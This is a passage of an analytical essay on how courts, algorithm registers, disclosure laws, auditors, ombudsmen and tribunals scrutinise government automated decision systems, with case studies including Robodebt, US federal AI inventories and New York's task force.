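Thompson never got a ruling on the policy under which the police had stopped him. Eleven days after his claim began in May 2024, the police asked to pause the case while they reviewed that policy, and they accepted that parts of it were unclear. They published a new policy in September. In December the police agreed to pay Thompson to settle the original claim. Only the challenge to the new policy remained, and the judges decided it almost two years after he first sued. The police had decided to review the old policy in March 2024, before the claim, so the lawsuit may not have caused the change.

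Other governments have used the similar tactic of withdrawing a disputed debt or system before a court could rule on it. Before Amato, Madeleine Masterton went to court to challenge a debt raised against her under Australia's Robodebt scheme. The government recalculated the debt as zero, which removed most of the dispute, and continued the scheme. In Britain, campaigners sued the Home Office in 2020 over software that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green groups, partly by nationality. The Home Office withdrew the software that August, before the hearing, without accepting that it was unlawful.

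Settling makes financial sense for the public body. Suppose settling with one claimant would cost £20,000, while losing would force the body to make changes costing £5 million. Even a 1% chance of losing has an expected cost of £50,000, which is more than the settlement. The claimant usually has good reasons to accept, since refusing means more delay and the risk of a large legal bill.

When the Home Office withdrew the visa tool, it helped every future applicant, which is more than many judgments achieve. Masterton's result was much worse for the public, because the government cancelled her debt but kept the system. Neither court made a ruling that would bind the next department to try something similar.

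### Evidence about the whole system

Even a case that reaches judgment may reveal little about a system's accuracy. If one in a thousand of the roughly 14,400 entitled families investigated in HMRC's Child Benefit search had sued, there would have been about 14 claims. If HMRC had been wrong about 10% of the families it investigated, instead of about 60%, there would have been about two. At either error rate, each claimant's file would have looked the same, with a travel record, a suspended payment and proof that the family lived in the UK. Nobody could estimate the error rate from the number of claims without knowing how likely a wronged family is to sue.

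Thompson and Carlo tried to show how the London policy worked as a whole. They submitted reports by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, to support their argument that the police could put cameras in almost any busy part of the city. Holgate and Farbey refused to admit the reports. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the reports dealt with how widely and how effectively the police could use the cameras, and did not help decide whether the policy was lawful.

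The judges, Holgate and Farbey, also noticed that the police seemed to have used identical watchlists, of between about 10,000 and 17,000 names, in different places. That could have supported the claim that officers were putting cameras in arbitrary locations and hoping that someone on the list would walk past. They agreed that the matching sizes were hard to explain as coincidence, but reached no conclusion because the way the claimants had prepared their case did not let the court test the point.

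The refusal of the expert evidence follows from the claimants' question, which was whether the policy was clear enough to count as law. A policy can meet that test and still be a bad idea. If they had argued that the cameras were disproportionate or racially biased, statistics would have been much harder to exclude. Huq's version of the *Tameside* duty would also make such evidence harder to exclude, because it would make a system's reliability part of a legal question.

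Some judges may still be reluctant to examine the technology. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards found that British courts often deferred to the government in cases about COVID-19 measures and did not look closely at the software. English law also presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Judges may also lack information. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, observed in a lecture summarised in Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making in government* that opaque algorithms make it difficult to understand how and why a decision was reached. A court that doesn't know the reason for a decision will struggle to judge whether its purpose was proper.

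Judges can master technical evidence when they get it. In *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found in 2019 that there were serious defects in Horizon, the accounting software that the state-owned Post Office had used to accuse its branch managers of theft. But this was an ordinary civil lawsuit with 555 claimants, expert witnesses and a long trial, and few people who lose a benefit could bring a case like that. Legal and funding costs took up about £46 million of the £57.75 million that the Post Office paid to settle.

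### Adding audits to the duty of candour

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards argue that automated systems are poorly scrutinised at each stage, from design to litigation, and call this the "deficient scrutiny problem". Officials buy or design a system with little outside input, and the developer could not be identified for at least 29 of the 55 British government systems on a public register. Parliament does not examine the code before officials start using it. If someone later sues, the court may defer to the government, and even a ruling against the government resolves only that case. The public may therefore never learn that a system is unlawful.

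One of their two proposals is to add algorithmic audits to the duty of candour (the other is a compulsory impact assessment before use). An audit would cover the data, the code and how officials use the results, and independent experts would help the judge understand it. This would change the duty considerably, because a body must at present disclose only relevant facts it already has, and an audit would often produce new ones.

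The obvious objections to an audit are cost and delay. Judicial review is supposed to be fairly quick, and a proper audit could take months. It would also give the parties more to dispute. In Thompson's case, Utley wrote three reports and a senior police official answered in two witness statements, which the judges compared to "a game of ping pong". If the losing side had to pay for an audit, many claimants would not dare to ask for one. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards acknowledge that auditing is not yet widespread and that the government may refuse to reveal how a system works, for example, to protect national security or a criminal investigation. They also accept that judicial review would still be limited to individual claims.

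A court could avoid much of the expense by using an audit that already exists. The government recommended in 2021 that departments review their automated systems periodically, and a department that had done so could hand over its latest report at little cost. The same report could be used in every later case about the system. But if the duty of candour covers only existing audits, a department that fears the results can avoid disclosing them by not doing an audit. Judges would therefore also need the power to order a new audit, at the department's expense, when the department has no recent evidence that its system works.

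## What registers and disclosure laws reveal, and how bodies limit them

People can challenge an automated system only if they know that a public body uses it. They can find out from an algorithm register, a public list in which a government describes its own systems, or through a freedom of information request. Politicians who expect to lose office have reasons to create rights to this information, but the officials who fill in the register forms and answer the requests usually do not have those reasons.

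### How a register works

The US federal inventory is one of the most detailed registers. As Das and colleagues explain, an executive order and an Act of Congress require federal agencies to list their uses of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, writes the questions and publishes the answers in a single file. For each use, the agency gives its purpose, output and stage, from planning to retirement.

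The agency also decides whether the use is "high-impact", which roughly means that its output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. If a high-impact use is already in operation, the agency must answer further questions about testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and appeals, which follow the minimum practices that US rules require for such uses. If an agency classifies a use as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", it must explain why. It can skip the further questions for every other use, so an agency's own classification determines how much it has to reveal.

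Outsiders seldom check register entries. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, point out that the body filing an entry is usually the one using the system, and that nobody has to verify what it writes. When the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed 20 federal inventories in 2023, it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Readers of a public file can see where a body has left a question blank, but not whether it has left out a whole system. Peljto and colleagues also cite a comparison of five jurisdictions, none of which had comprehensive, legally enforceable disclosure standards.

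In many countries, public bodies can choose whether to register their uses of AI. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, cite a survey of 36 countries, 35 of which used AI in government. Only three had a compulsory register, and another ten had a voluntary one. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in 2024.

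### Following systems through the US inventory

Das and colleagues tried to follow the same systems through the releases for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which had 710, 2,133 and 3,611 entries. This was difficult because the 2024 file had no identification numbers and the other two used different formats. The researchers first linked entries from the same agency with matching titles, then scored the remaining possible pairs from 0 to 1, with 72% of the weight on the title, 20% on the description and 8% on the office responsible. An algorithm proposed the best one-to-one matches, and one researcher reviewed the most similar pairs by hand. For 2024 and 2025, the reviewer accepted 170 of 186 pairs. The rejected pairs included the Climate Change Assessment Tool and the DHS Asset Assessment Tool, which have similar names.

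About 62% of the 2024 entries (1,332) were matched to entries from 2025. Agencies may have dropped the other systems, or renamed, merged or split them. The findings therefore describe the systems that were easiest to track between the two years.

Some information disappeared because OMB stopped asking for it. The file had 10 columns in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. In 2025, OMB no longer asked whether a system could act without direct human involvement, which is important for working out whether an official really made a decision. But on the shorter form, agencies left blank fewer than 3% of the required answers about who had developed a system, down from about one in five in 2024.

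The classification rules also changed. In 2024 agencies labelled uses as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither, and in 2025 OMB merged the first three labels into "high-impact". Most uses stayed in the equivalent category, as expected, because the definition still covered the same kinds of effects.

| Classification in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | Not high-impact | Blank |
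|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting (272 uses) | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Neither (1,045 uses) | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |

However, 44 of the 272 uses in the top category, about one in six, left it. Agencies no longer had to answer the questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for any of these that were in operation. Some of the moves may have corrected an earlier overestimate of risk, but outsiders cannot tell which ones did. Agencies had to justify a move to the middle category but not a move straight to "not high-impact", and they gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses that made that second move.

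Agencies added and dropped answers between 2024 and 2025 even when the question and the category stayed the same. Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer in both years for the same uses, on development, personal information, data and security authorisation. The Department of Justice supplied 89% of the new answers, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 84% of the lost ones. In 2024, Justice left the question about personal information blank in every entry that required an answer, and in 2025 it left none blank. VA did almost exactly the reverse. Dozens of unrelated systems are unlikely to have changed in the same way at the same time, so a more plausible explanation is that each department changed how it filled in the form.

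In 2024 VA disclosed that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left that answer blank, and nothing indicates that the score had changed. Only 26 matched uses required an answer about impact assessments in both years, and nine of those answers were missing in 2025. This file may make VA look worse than it deserves, since VA filled in most of its missing risk answers after a deadline in April 2026. It moved the remaining uses to categories that did not require risk answers.

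### Registers in other countries

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read all 409 entries and found that they came from only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. Some of the others may not use AI, but a reader cannot tell these from organisations that use it and did not report it. About 86% of the listed systems were for internal use, and nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used.

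Canada's register does list some sensitive systems. One is SSAName3, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. But the entries seldom explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes, and the SSAName3 entry would give a traveller little to use in a complaint.

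Germany has no national register that agencies must use. Peljto and colleagues turned a proposal for one into a checklist and applied it to two existing platforms, using only publicly visible information. The platform closest to a register, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (roughly, "marketplace of AI opportunities"), is voluntary and described 115 active systems in May 2026. It has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation. The other platform mainly promotes research and industry, and publishes nothing about risk. The researchers acknowledge that the checklist is a crude measure, because a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of people's rights. The overall scores therefore understate how serious the empty fields are.

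Das and Guha compared registers using 8,368 records covering 72 countries, and grouped their contents under 23 topics. All the registers named the system and the organisation responsible for it. Only the American one covered appeals, and only the American and Dutch ones covered risks. The US inventory covered 21 of the 23 topics, but on average agencies completed only 55% of the fields. Argentina's register covered five topics and was fully completed. A completion rate means little unless readers know which topics the register covers, since a half-completed American entry may still be more useful than a complete Argentine one.

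Das and Guha also compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European database of technology in government. The British register had 133 entries and the database had 135 for Britain, but the researchers could confirm only six systems in both. The two sources define and collect entries differently, and the matching probably missed some. Even so, anyone relying on one list would miss most of the systems on the other.

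The Dutch experience suggests that even a fairly full register entry can leave out hazards. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied one city's entry for Avola, software that applies the legal rules on welfare benefits to help caseworkers decide who is eligible. The entry covered the data, the relevant laws, the caseworkers' role and the complaints procedure. In workshops and interviews, eight people from the city, campaign groups and ombudsmen's offices identified hazards that the entry alone did not show, including wrongful refusals, a gradual decline in the system's performance, and claimants being unable to contest a mistake. Eight people are too few to establish how common such hazards are, but they knew how the system fitted into the rest of the welfare office, which is hard to record in a register entry.

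### New York City's missing list

New York City politicians weakened a disclosure law before they passed it. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a critical history edited for a coalition of campaigners, describes each version. In August 2017, council member James Vacca proposed that agencies publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. Officials objected that this could create security risks and help people "game" the systems. A later draft required a public list of systems and their purposes. The bill the council passed that December, by 47 votes to 0, required neither the code nor the list and created a task force to make recommendations.

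The task force combined city officials and outside experts, and the experts repeatedly asked which systems the city was using. In April 2019 the members still had not agreed on what counted as an automated decision system. The chairs told the council that month that the members had not yet reviewed any New York system and that the city did not plan to produce a list, even for the task force.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) gave different reasons for the difficulty in its final report. The law's definition was so broad that it might include a spreadsheet that added up a column of figures. Some members also worried that showing them examples could breach rules on privacy, security or proprietary information, and the law exempted proprietary information from disclosure. The city's lawyers eventually cleared four examples for review, from the transport, police,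 education and fire departments.

The two sides still disagreed about who was to blame. According to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn*, Albert Fox Cahn, a campaigner who took part in some of the meetings, accused the city of delays and "outright denials". A city spokesman replied that Cahn had attended only three of several dozen meetings and had misrepresented the facts. But the chairs' testimony supports Cahn's main complaint. Defining an automated decision system was a real but solvable problem. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes an outside member who argued that a spreadsheet's purpose could determine whether it counted as one. The AI Now Institute, a research group, had also compiled its own list of systems from press reports and public documents.

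The city later did much of what it had resisted. The New York City Council's *Local Law 35 of 2022* requires annual reporting on agencies' algorithmic tools. An official told the council that 45 agencies had taken part in the previous year's reporting, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). The report for 2025 covered a record number of agencies and tools (NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools*, 2026).

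The reports also stopped giving the number of tools that agencies had identified, and gave only the number they had reported. In citymeetings.nyc's *QA on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024), a council member asked why. An official attributed the change to the move from an earlier executive order to the new system, and said that compliance had been 100% in all four years. Outsiders cannot easily test that claim without the missing figure, because the gap between the two numbers would give them a rough idea of what agencies had left out.

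### Source code and the courts

A person who already knows about a system can ask for more than a register contains. Italy's education ministry used an algorithm that sent teachers far from the schools they had asked for. In two 2019 judgments on the dispute, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, held that people must be able to learn how an automated decision about them was made, including who wrote the software, what data it used and how it ranked priorities. An administrative court in Rome had already ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code of a related system, after the ministry offered only a description.

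The Council of State also dealt with trade secrecy. It reasoned that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. This puts the burden on the supplier, who, unlike the person affected by the decision, can choose before signing the contract whether the business is worth the disclosure.

In Spain, Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, requested the code of BOSCO, software that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio had found that BOSCO was turning down some people who were entitled to the discount. The government refused to release the code, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed. In September 2025, about seven years after the request, the Supreme Court ruled for Civio.

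Source code was especially valuable here because BOSCO applies fixed legal rules, so a programmer can compare the code with the regulations and find the line that wrongly excludes someone. With a machine-learning system, a programmer may learn little from the code without the training data and test results. Code would not have revealed much about HMRC's Child Benefit search either, since the main faults were in the travel records and the decision to drop the payroll check. An investigator would have learned more from the pilot results.

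### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Trade secrecy is probably the hardest reason for withholding information for a member of the public to challenge. The privacy group EPIC spent 14 months investigating 29 systems at about 20 agencies in Washington, D.C. Route Fifty's *How to reduce citizen harm from automated decision systems* reports that EPIC could not access every system, because many agencies cited companies' claims of trade secrets or other commercial protections.

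A supplier has a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying its code. That interest is much weaker for the system's purpose, the data it uses and how often it is wrong, because a competitor could not rebuild the system from that information. Governments can also make disclosure a condition of the contract. Nextgov quotes Richardson as saying that New York should use its purchasing power this way. A small council has less leverage and might have to pay more or lose a bidder, but it could join with other councils to demand the same terms.

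The risk of cheating can justify hiding thresholds from the public, but is a poor reason to hide a system's existence. Canada has published the name and purpose of a tool that flags high-risk travellers, who presumably have at least as strong a motive to evade detection as anyone dealing with New York's school or fire department. The risk of cheating is also a weak reason to withhold BOSCO's code, because the eligibility rules are already public. Someone who reads the code and adjusts their application to meet those rules qualifies for the discount legitimately.

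Police and border agencies have a stronger case for secrecy. The EU's AI Act creates a database of high-risk systems but puts those used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section closed to the public. Regulators can inspect that section, but the public cannot see many of the systems that can lead to someone's arrest or deportation, and the people affected cannot judge whether regulators are using their access. Publishing the name and general purpose of most such systems would reduce this problem with little risk to security.

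Some governments say full disclosure would be too much work. A register that listed every spreadsheet would be expensive and few people would read it, so it makes sense to focus on systems with serious effects. The weakness is that agencies usually decide for themselves which systems those are.

### Complying on paper

A public body can meet a disclosure rule while revealing very little. The European example in the table comes from Peljto and colleagues, and the American ones come from Das and colleagues.

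| Method | Example | How an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | European Commission guidance says that linear and logistic regression are not AI, so a risk score built with them could stay off an AI register. | Ask which decisions use a score, whatever the technique |
| Reclassification | PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, has two entries for 2025. The Bureau of Prisons said it was not high-impact, and another Justice office said it was. | Compare entries for the same or similar systems |
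| Template answers | Justice used one identical sentence to explain why 32 different uses were not high-impact. | Search the file for repeated text |
| Missing identifiers | In the 2025 file, 704 entries had no identification number. | Keep old releases and match titles and descriptions |
| Summary reporting | 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in a separate file that asked nothing about its data or oversight. | Request records of how one office uses it |

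None of these examples proves that anyone meant to hide something. The Commission was interpreting a law on AI rather than designing a register. A department might use one sentence for 32 systems because it made the same legal judgement about all of them, and a form that listed every employee's use of Copilot would be absurd. But these methods both save work and reduce exposure, so a body with no wish to deceive may still gradually adopt them.

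Das and colleagues recommend that agencies explain every change of category and keep the same identifier from year to year, which would make some of these ways of limiting disclosure harder to use. They also recommend that OMB distinguish late answers from those the law allows an agency to withhold. These changes would make omissions easier to spot, but someone would still need the power to demand the missing answers.

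### What registers have changed

The best-documented effects are inside public bodies. Peljto et al. and de Troya et al. both cite a study of Dutch registers by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that filling in an entry makes officials consider whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they are managing the risks. Nieuwenhuizen calls this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Outside reviewers benefited less. Dutch oversight authorities and campaign groups said the published information was of limited use. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights, and more than half of municipalities had registered nothing.

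It is harder to show that a register has ended a harmful system. The US Department of Homeland Security used a risk score called Hurricane Score in managing immigration cases. In its 2024 inventory entry for the score, the department mentioned possible bias and a process for contesting a result. In 2025 it no longer mentioned bias and wrote that the law precluded an appeal. In July 2026 it listed the score as retired. Public attention may have contributed, but the department could also have had technical or financial reasons, and an inventory entry would look the same either way.

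A list of systems can also help people make better requests, because a request that names a system is harder to deflect than a general question about algorithms. When New York would not provide a list, AI Now published its own, and MuckRock, a news site that specialises in public records, then requested documents about the systems on it.

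## What auditors, ombudsmen and tribunals can find and cannot order

Register entries and source code are useful only if someone has the time, skill and authority to examine them. Most governments already have people who do this kind of work. Audit offices check how public bodies spend money and manage their programmes. Ombudsmen investigate unfair or incompetent treatment. In the United States, inspectors general inside each agency look for waste, fraud and abuse. Tribunals hear appeals against individual decisions, more cheaply and less formally than courts.

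The table shows how the four powers usually fall among them, although the details vary between countries.

| Reviewer | See | Judge | Order a change | Impose a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit office | Files and staff across a whole system | Against value for money, good management or its own checklist | No, it recommends | Publicity and questions in the legislature |
| Ombudsman | Documents and answers, after a complaint or on its own initiative | Against the law and fair treatment | Usually no, it recommends | Publicity and a report to the legislature |
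| US inspector general | Records throughout one agency | Against the law, efficiency and honesty | No, it recommends | A report to Congress or a referral to prosecutors |
| Australian tribunal | Evidence about one claimant | Against the law and the facts of the case | Yes, it can replace the decision | Its decision binds the agency, but only in that case |

Auditors and ombudsmen can study a whole system but cannot order changes to it. A tribunal can change a decision, but it reviews only the case before it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that an Australian tribunal "stands in the shoes" of the official and makes the decision again, using new evidence if there is any. It can cancel one person's debt but cannot order the agency to stop using the software.

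Inspectors general are only partly external. The agency under review does not choose them, but the president, who is in charge of the agency, appoints many of them and can dismiss them.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is an audit office and not a court, began its work on algorithms by writing a standard, because the government had no set of basic requirements. It consulted many government organisations. That probably made the standard more practical and harder to dismiss, but it also gave those organisations some influence over the standard they would later be audited against.

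The framework, which the auditors published with *Understanding algorithms* (2021), covers five subjects. The auditors ask who is responsible for the algorithm and what it is for, whether the data and model are sound, and whether the organisation protects people's privacy. They also check ordinary computer controls, such as who can log in and change the software. The last subject is ethics, including whether people can understand the algorithm and find out where to object. The 2021 report concluded that the government had designed its algorithms more around its own interests than around those of citizens.

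For the next stage, the auditors used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms at nine organisations (Netherlands Court of Audit, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). Some did simple supporting work, such as finding the right address for a traffic fine. Others partly automated decisions, such as whether to award housing benefit.

Three of the nine met all the basic requirements and six did not. The police, for example, did not check for bias in software that predicted where and when incidents were likely. The office responsible for identity documents could not judge for itself whether its algorithm was assessing passport photographs correctly.

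The Netherlands Court of Audit found drawbacks to switching an algorithm off. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, officials had more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

The auditors did not choose the nine algorithms at random, so six out of nine can't be used to estimate how many Dutch government algorithms are faulty. The framework also mainly tests whether an organisation has its algorithm under control. Auditors using it could pass a well-documented algorithm that gives some people the wrong answer, or fail an accurate one because nobody had written down who was responsible for it. Britain's National Audit Office instead followed one system, HMRC's Child Benefit search, from start to finish, so it could show how a dropped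 check had affected families. This approach gives better evidence of harm, but it takes a lot of work and covers only one system.

The Dutch auditors' next large study, a survey in October 2024, found that 70 government bodies were using AI systems, 82 of which had regulatory or compliance roles (Dutch News, 2024). Most systems were in the "minimal risk" category, though the auditors warned that these could still endanger privacy. The survey did not test each system against the 2021 framework, so it does not show whether the six that failed in 2022 had improved. In July 2024 the Dutch privacy authority, which can impose fines and the auditors cannot, warned that government agencies were still widely using algorithms that discriminate, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

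### Weakening a reviewer

A government can dismiss the officials who scrutinise it. On 24 January 2025, four days after Donald Trump returned to office, the White House dismissed 17 inspectors general. AccessWDUN (2025), a local news site, reported that each received the same two-sentence email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason. The dismissals affected all but two of the cabinet agencies that had an inspector general.

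Congress created these posts in 1978, after Watergate. The law lets a president remove an inspector general but requires 30 days' notice to Congress, with reasons. Trump gave neither, and eight of the 17 he removed sued. The Justice Department argued that he could remove them "at any time and with no preconditions". According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, the department pointed out that the duty to notify Congress was in a separate sentence from the power to remove.

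Judge Ana Reyes rejected that argument in September 2025. FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* quotes her as finding it "obvious" that he had broken the law. But she refused to reinstate the eight because they had not shown irreparable harm. Their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm", she held, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). Her reasoning makes sense if the president could have given notice and lawfully dismissed them a month later. It also means that the notice rule gave them very little protection once he had ignored it.

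Stronger job protection also failed in December 2025, when an appeals court upheld Trump's dismissal of two independent board members whom the law allowed him to remove only for cause. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reports that the judges considered those limits invalid because the officials exercised executive power. Inspectors general mostly investigate and recommend, so the ruling does not settle whether limits on removing them are valid. Those still in office nevertheless have reason to be careful about embarrassing the president. The Government Accountability Office is safer because it works for Congress.

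Cutting a reviewer's budget attracts less attention than abolishing it. Australia's Administrative Review Council used to monitor the country's system of administrative law. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, recalls that the 2015–16 budget ended the council's funding, although Parliament never repealed the law that created it. The same budget included the Robodebt scheme. The timing may be a coincidence, but Kyrou, the judge who then headed the federal tribunal, thinks the council would probably have called publicly for Robodebt to end had it still been funded. A reviewer can also fall behind without a budget cut. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

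Appointments can weaken a reviewer. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* describes the old Australian tribunal as "stacked" with former members of parliament, staff and associates of the governing Coalition. Such appointments don't necessarily make any particular ruling wrong, but claimants have less reason to trust a tribunal if they think its members owe their jobs to the government.

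### How Robodebt produced a false debt

Robodebt is the best-documented case of an automated system that kept running after almost every kind of reviewer had examined it. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. Before Robodebt, staff picked out the files most likely to show an overpayment and often asked employers for details. Robodebt's software instead compared averaged tax records with the earnings claimants had reported, and claimants had to explain any difference.

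Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. A claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and then loses 50 cents of it for each extra dollar. (The real rules were more complicated.) A casual worker earns A$1,300 in each of 12 fortnights and nothing in the other 14, and reports this correctly. Her annual income is A$15,600, an average of A$600 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 12 fortnights with work | 14 fortnights without work |
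|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,300 | A$0 |
| Benefit correctly paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Averaged earnings | A$600 | A$600 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | A$250 | A$250 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$250 |

If she could not find her old payslips, the department would demand 14 × A$250, or A$3,500. It could then add a 10% "recovery fee", bringing the bill to A$3,850, although she owed nothing. The calculation also left out the 12 fortnights in which the same average would have entitled her to an extra A$250. Even with those credited, the department would still have claimed A$500.

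The average would have been accurate for someone who earned A$600 every fortnight. The errors therefore mainly affected people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of the year. Many had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, which nobody had told them to keep.

### What ministers knew at the start

In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging a person's earnings was inconsistent with the law, which required the department to use what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

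That advice should have stopped the scheme or led to a change in the law. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, approved further work on the proposal, based on a paper that mentioned that legislation might be needed. But the version that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March did not mention averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

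The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people involved, explains part of what happened in between. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, misled officials at Social Services by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging. Those officials then stopped insisting on new legislation. Ministers had little chance of noticing, since the scheme was one of 51 social services proposals in that year's budget.

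The proposal covered 866,857 possible overpayments and was projected to save about A$1 billion. The Royal Commission concluded from the results of a 2015 pilot that about 60% of the planned checks could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. Managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, so the pilot did not stop the rollout.

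No external reviewer had examined the scheme by this stage. Only people inside the government could have stopped it, and those who understood the legal problem did not make the final decision.

### What officials told the Ombudsman

By the end of 2016, newspapers were reporting many complaints about Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation on its own initiative in January 2017. This was probably the best chance to end the scheme early, because the Ombudsman could ask for documents about the whole system, including the 2014 advice.

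On 15 January, the day before the Ombudsman's staff first met Social Services, officials there learned from Human Services that it was using averaging when it had no other information. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, asked for new legal advice on whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort". The lawyer who wrote the advice later vaguely remembered a conversation about needing to find a legal basis. In the advice, which arrived on 24 January, she answered yes, but "on a general basis", without knowing which data the department would use or for what period.

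The Ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of the report for comment. An official there wrote to colleagues that they had a chance to "effectively co-write the report", because the investigators were short of time and could copy and paste the department's wording. Another set the goal of removing problem areas, particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. Agencies normally correct factual mistakes in a draft, and this is often useful, but these officials also wanted to change the conclusions.

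When the Ombudsman asked to see the legal advice about averaging, Social Services first left out the 2014 advice. The department handed this over on 1 March, with the new advice and an explanation that the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found misleading. According to the explanation, Human Services had adjusted the scheme in response to the earlier concerns, so the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal.

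The Ombudsman's office therefore had the most important document before it finished its report, but it lacked the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the 2014 advice described essentially the same scheme. Investigators could still have been more suspicious of two conflicting pieces of legal advice, especially as the second was only a few weeks old. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. Human Services, which had paused it in January to make improvements, restarted it.

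The Ombudsman raised concerns about legality again in 2018, and the department replied that it used averaging only when claimants had not provided better information. By then the department could also cite a favourable report, and a weak review can be worse than none if it makes a faulty system look safe.

Human Services had also hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help with the scheme. The Royal Commission found that PwC had largely completed a report and that the department paid the rest of the fee without receiving the report. Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department, was accused of telling PwC not to deliver it, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that she had not acted corruptly. PwC was working for the department, so nobody outside the department had a right to the findings.

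### Hundreds of rulings that stayed private

In March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman cleared the scheme, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that an average based on tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt. Carney, a law professor who had served on tribunals for almost 40 years, had asked Human Services specific legal questions. The department did not attend the hearing, and its written reply left two of his questions unanswered.

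The department decided that it had no grounds to appeal and accepted that it had lost the claimant's case, but it kept using averaging for everyone else. Carney ruled against the method four more times that year. According to Kyrou, between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. Human Services relied on this disagreement to justify continuing. The Royal Commission found that argument weak because, unlike Carney, the members who accepted averaging had not considered the relevant law.

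Nobody outside could see that the department was losing about four out of five of these cases, because the tribunal held first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. An appeal by the department would have taken a case to a higher level, whose decisions were usually public. In May 2018 one of the department's lawyers advised against appealing because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole scheme.

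This cost the department very little, much like settling a court case to avoid a precedent. The 431 rulings amounted to about one for every thousand people from whom the government unlawfully claimed money, so the department could lose every appeal and still keep nearly all of it.

The rulings did not circulate widely inside the department either. The official who ran its internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Royal Commission found that nobody told the secretary, who headed the department, about the adverse rulings, even though the law required the secretary to take account of relevant decisions. The lawyers knew about the rulings but treated each one as closing a single case, not as a warning about the scheme.

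In September 2017 Carney learned by email that the government would not reappoint him. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. He was now free to criticise Robodebt in public, and the article he published in 2018 helped persuade Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that averaging was not lawful. The department left the advice as a draft and did not act on it.

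### The court case and the repayments

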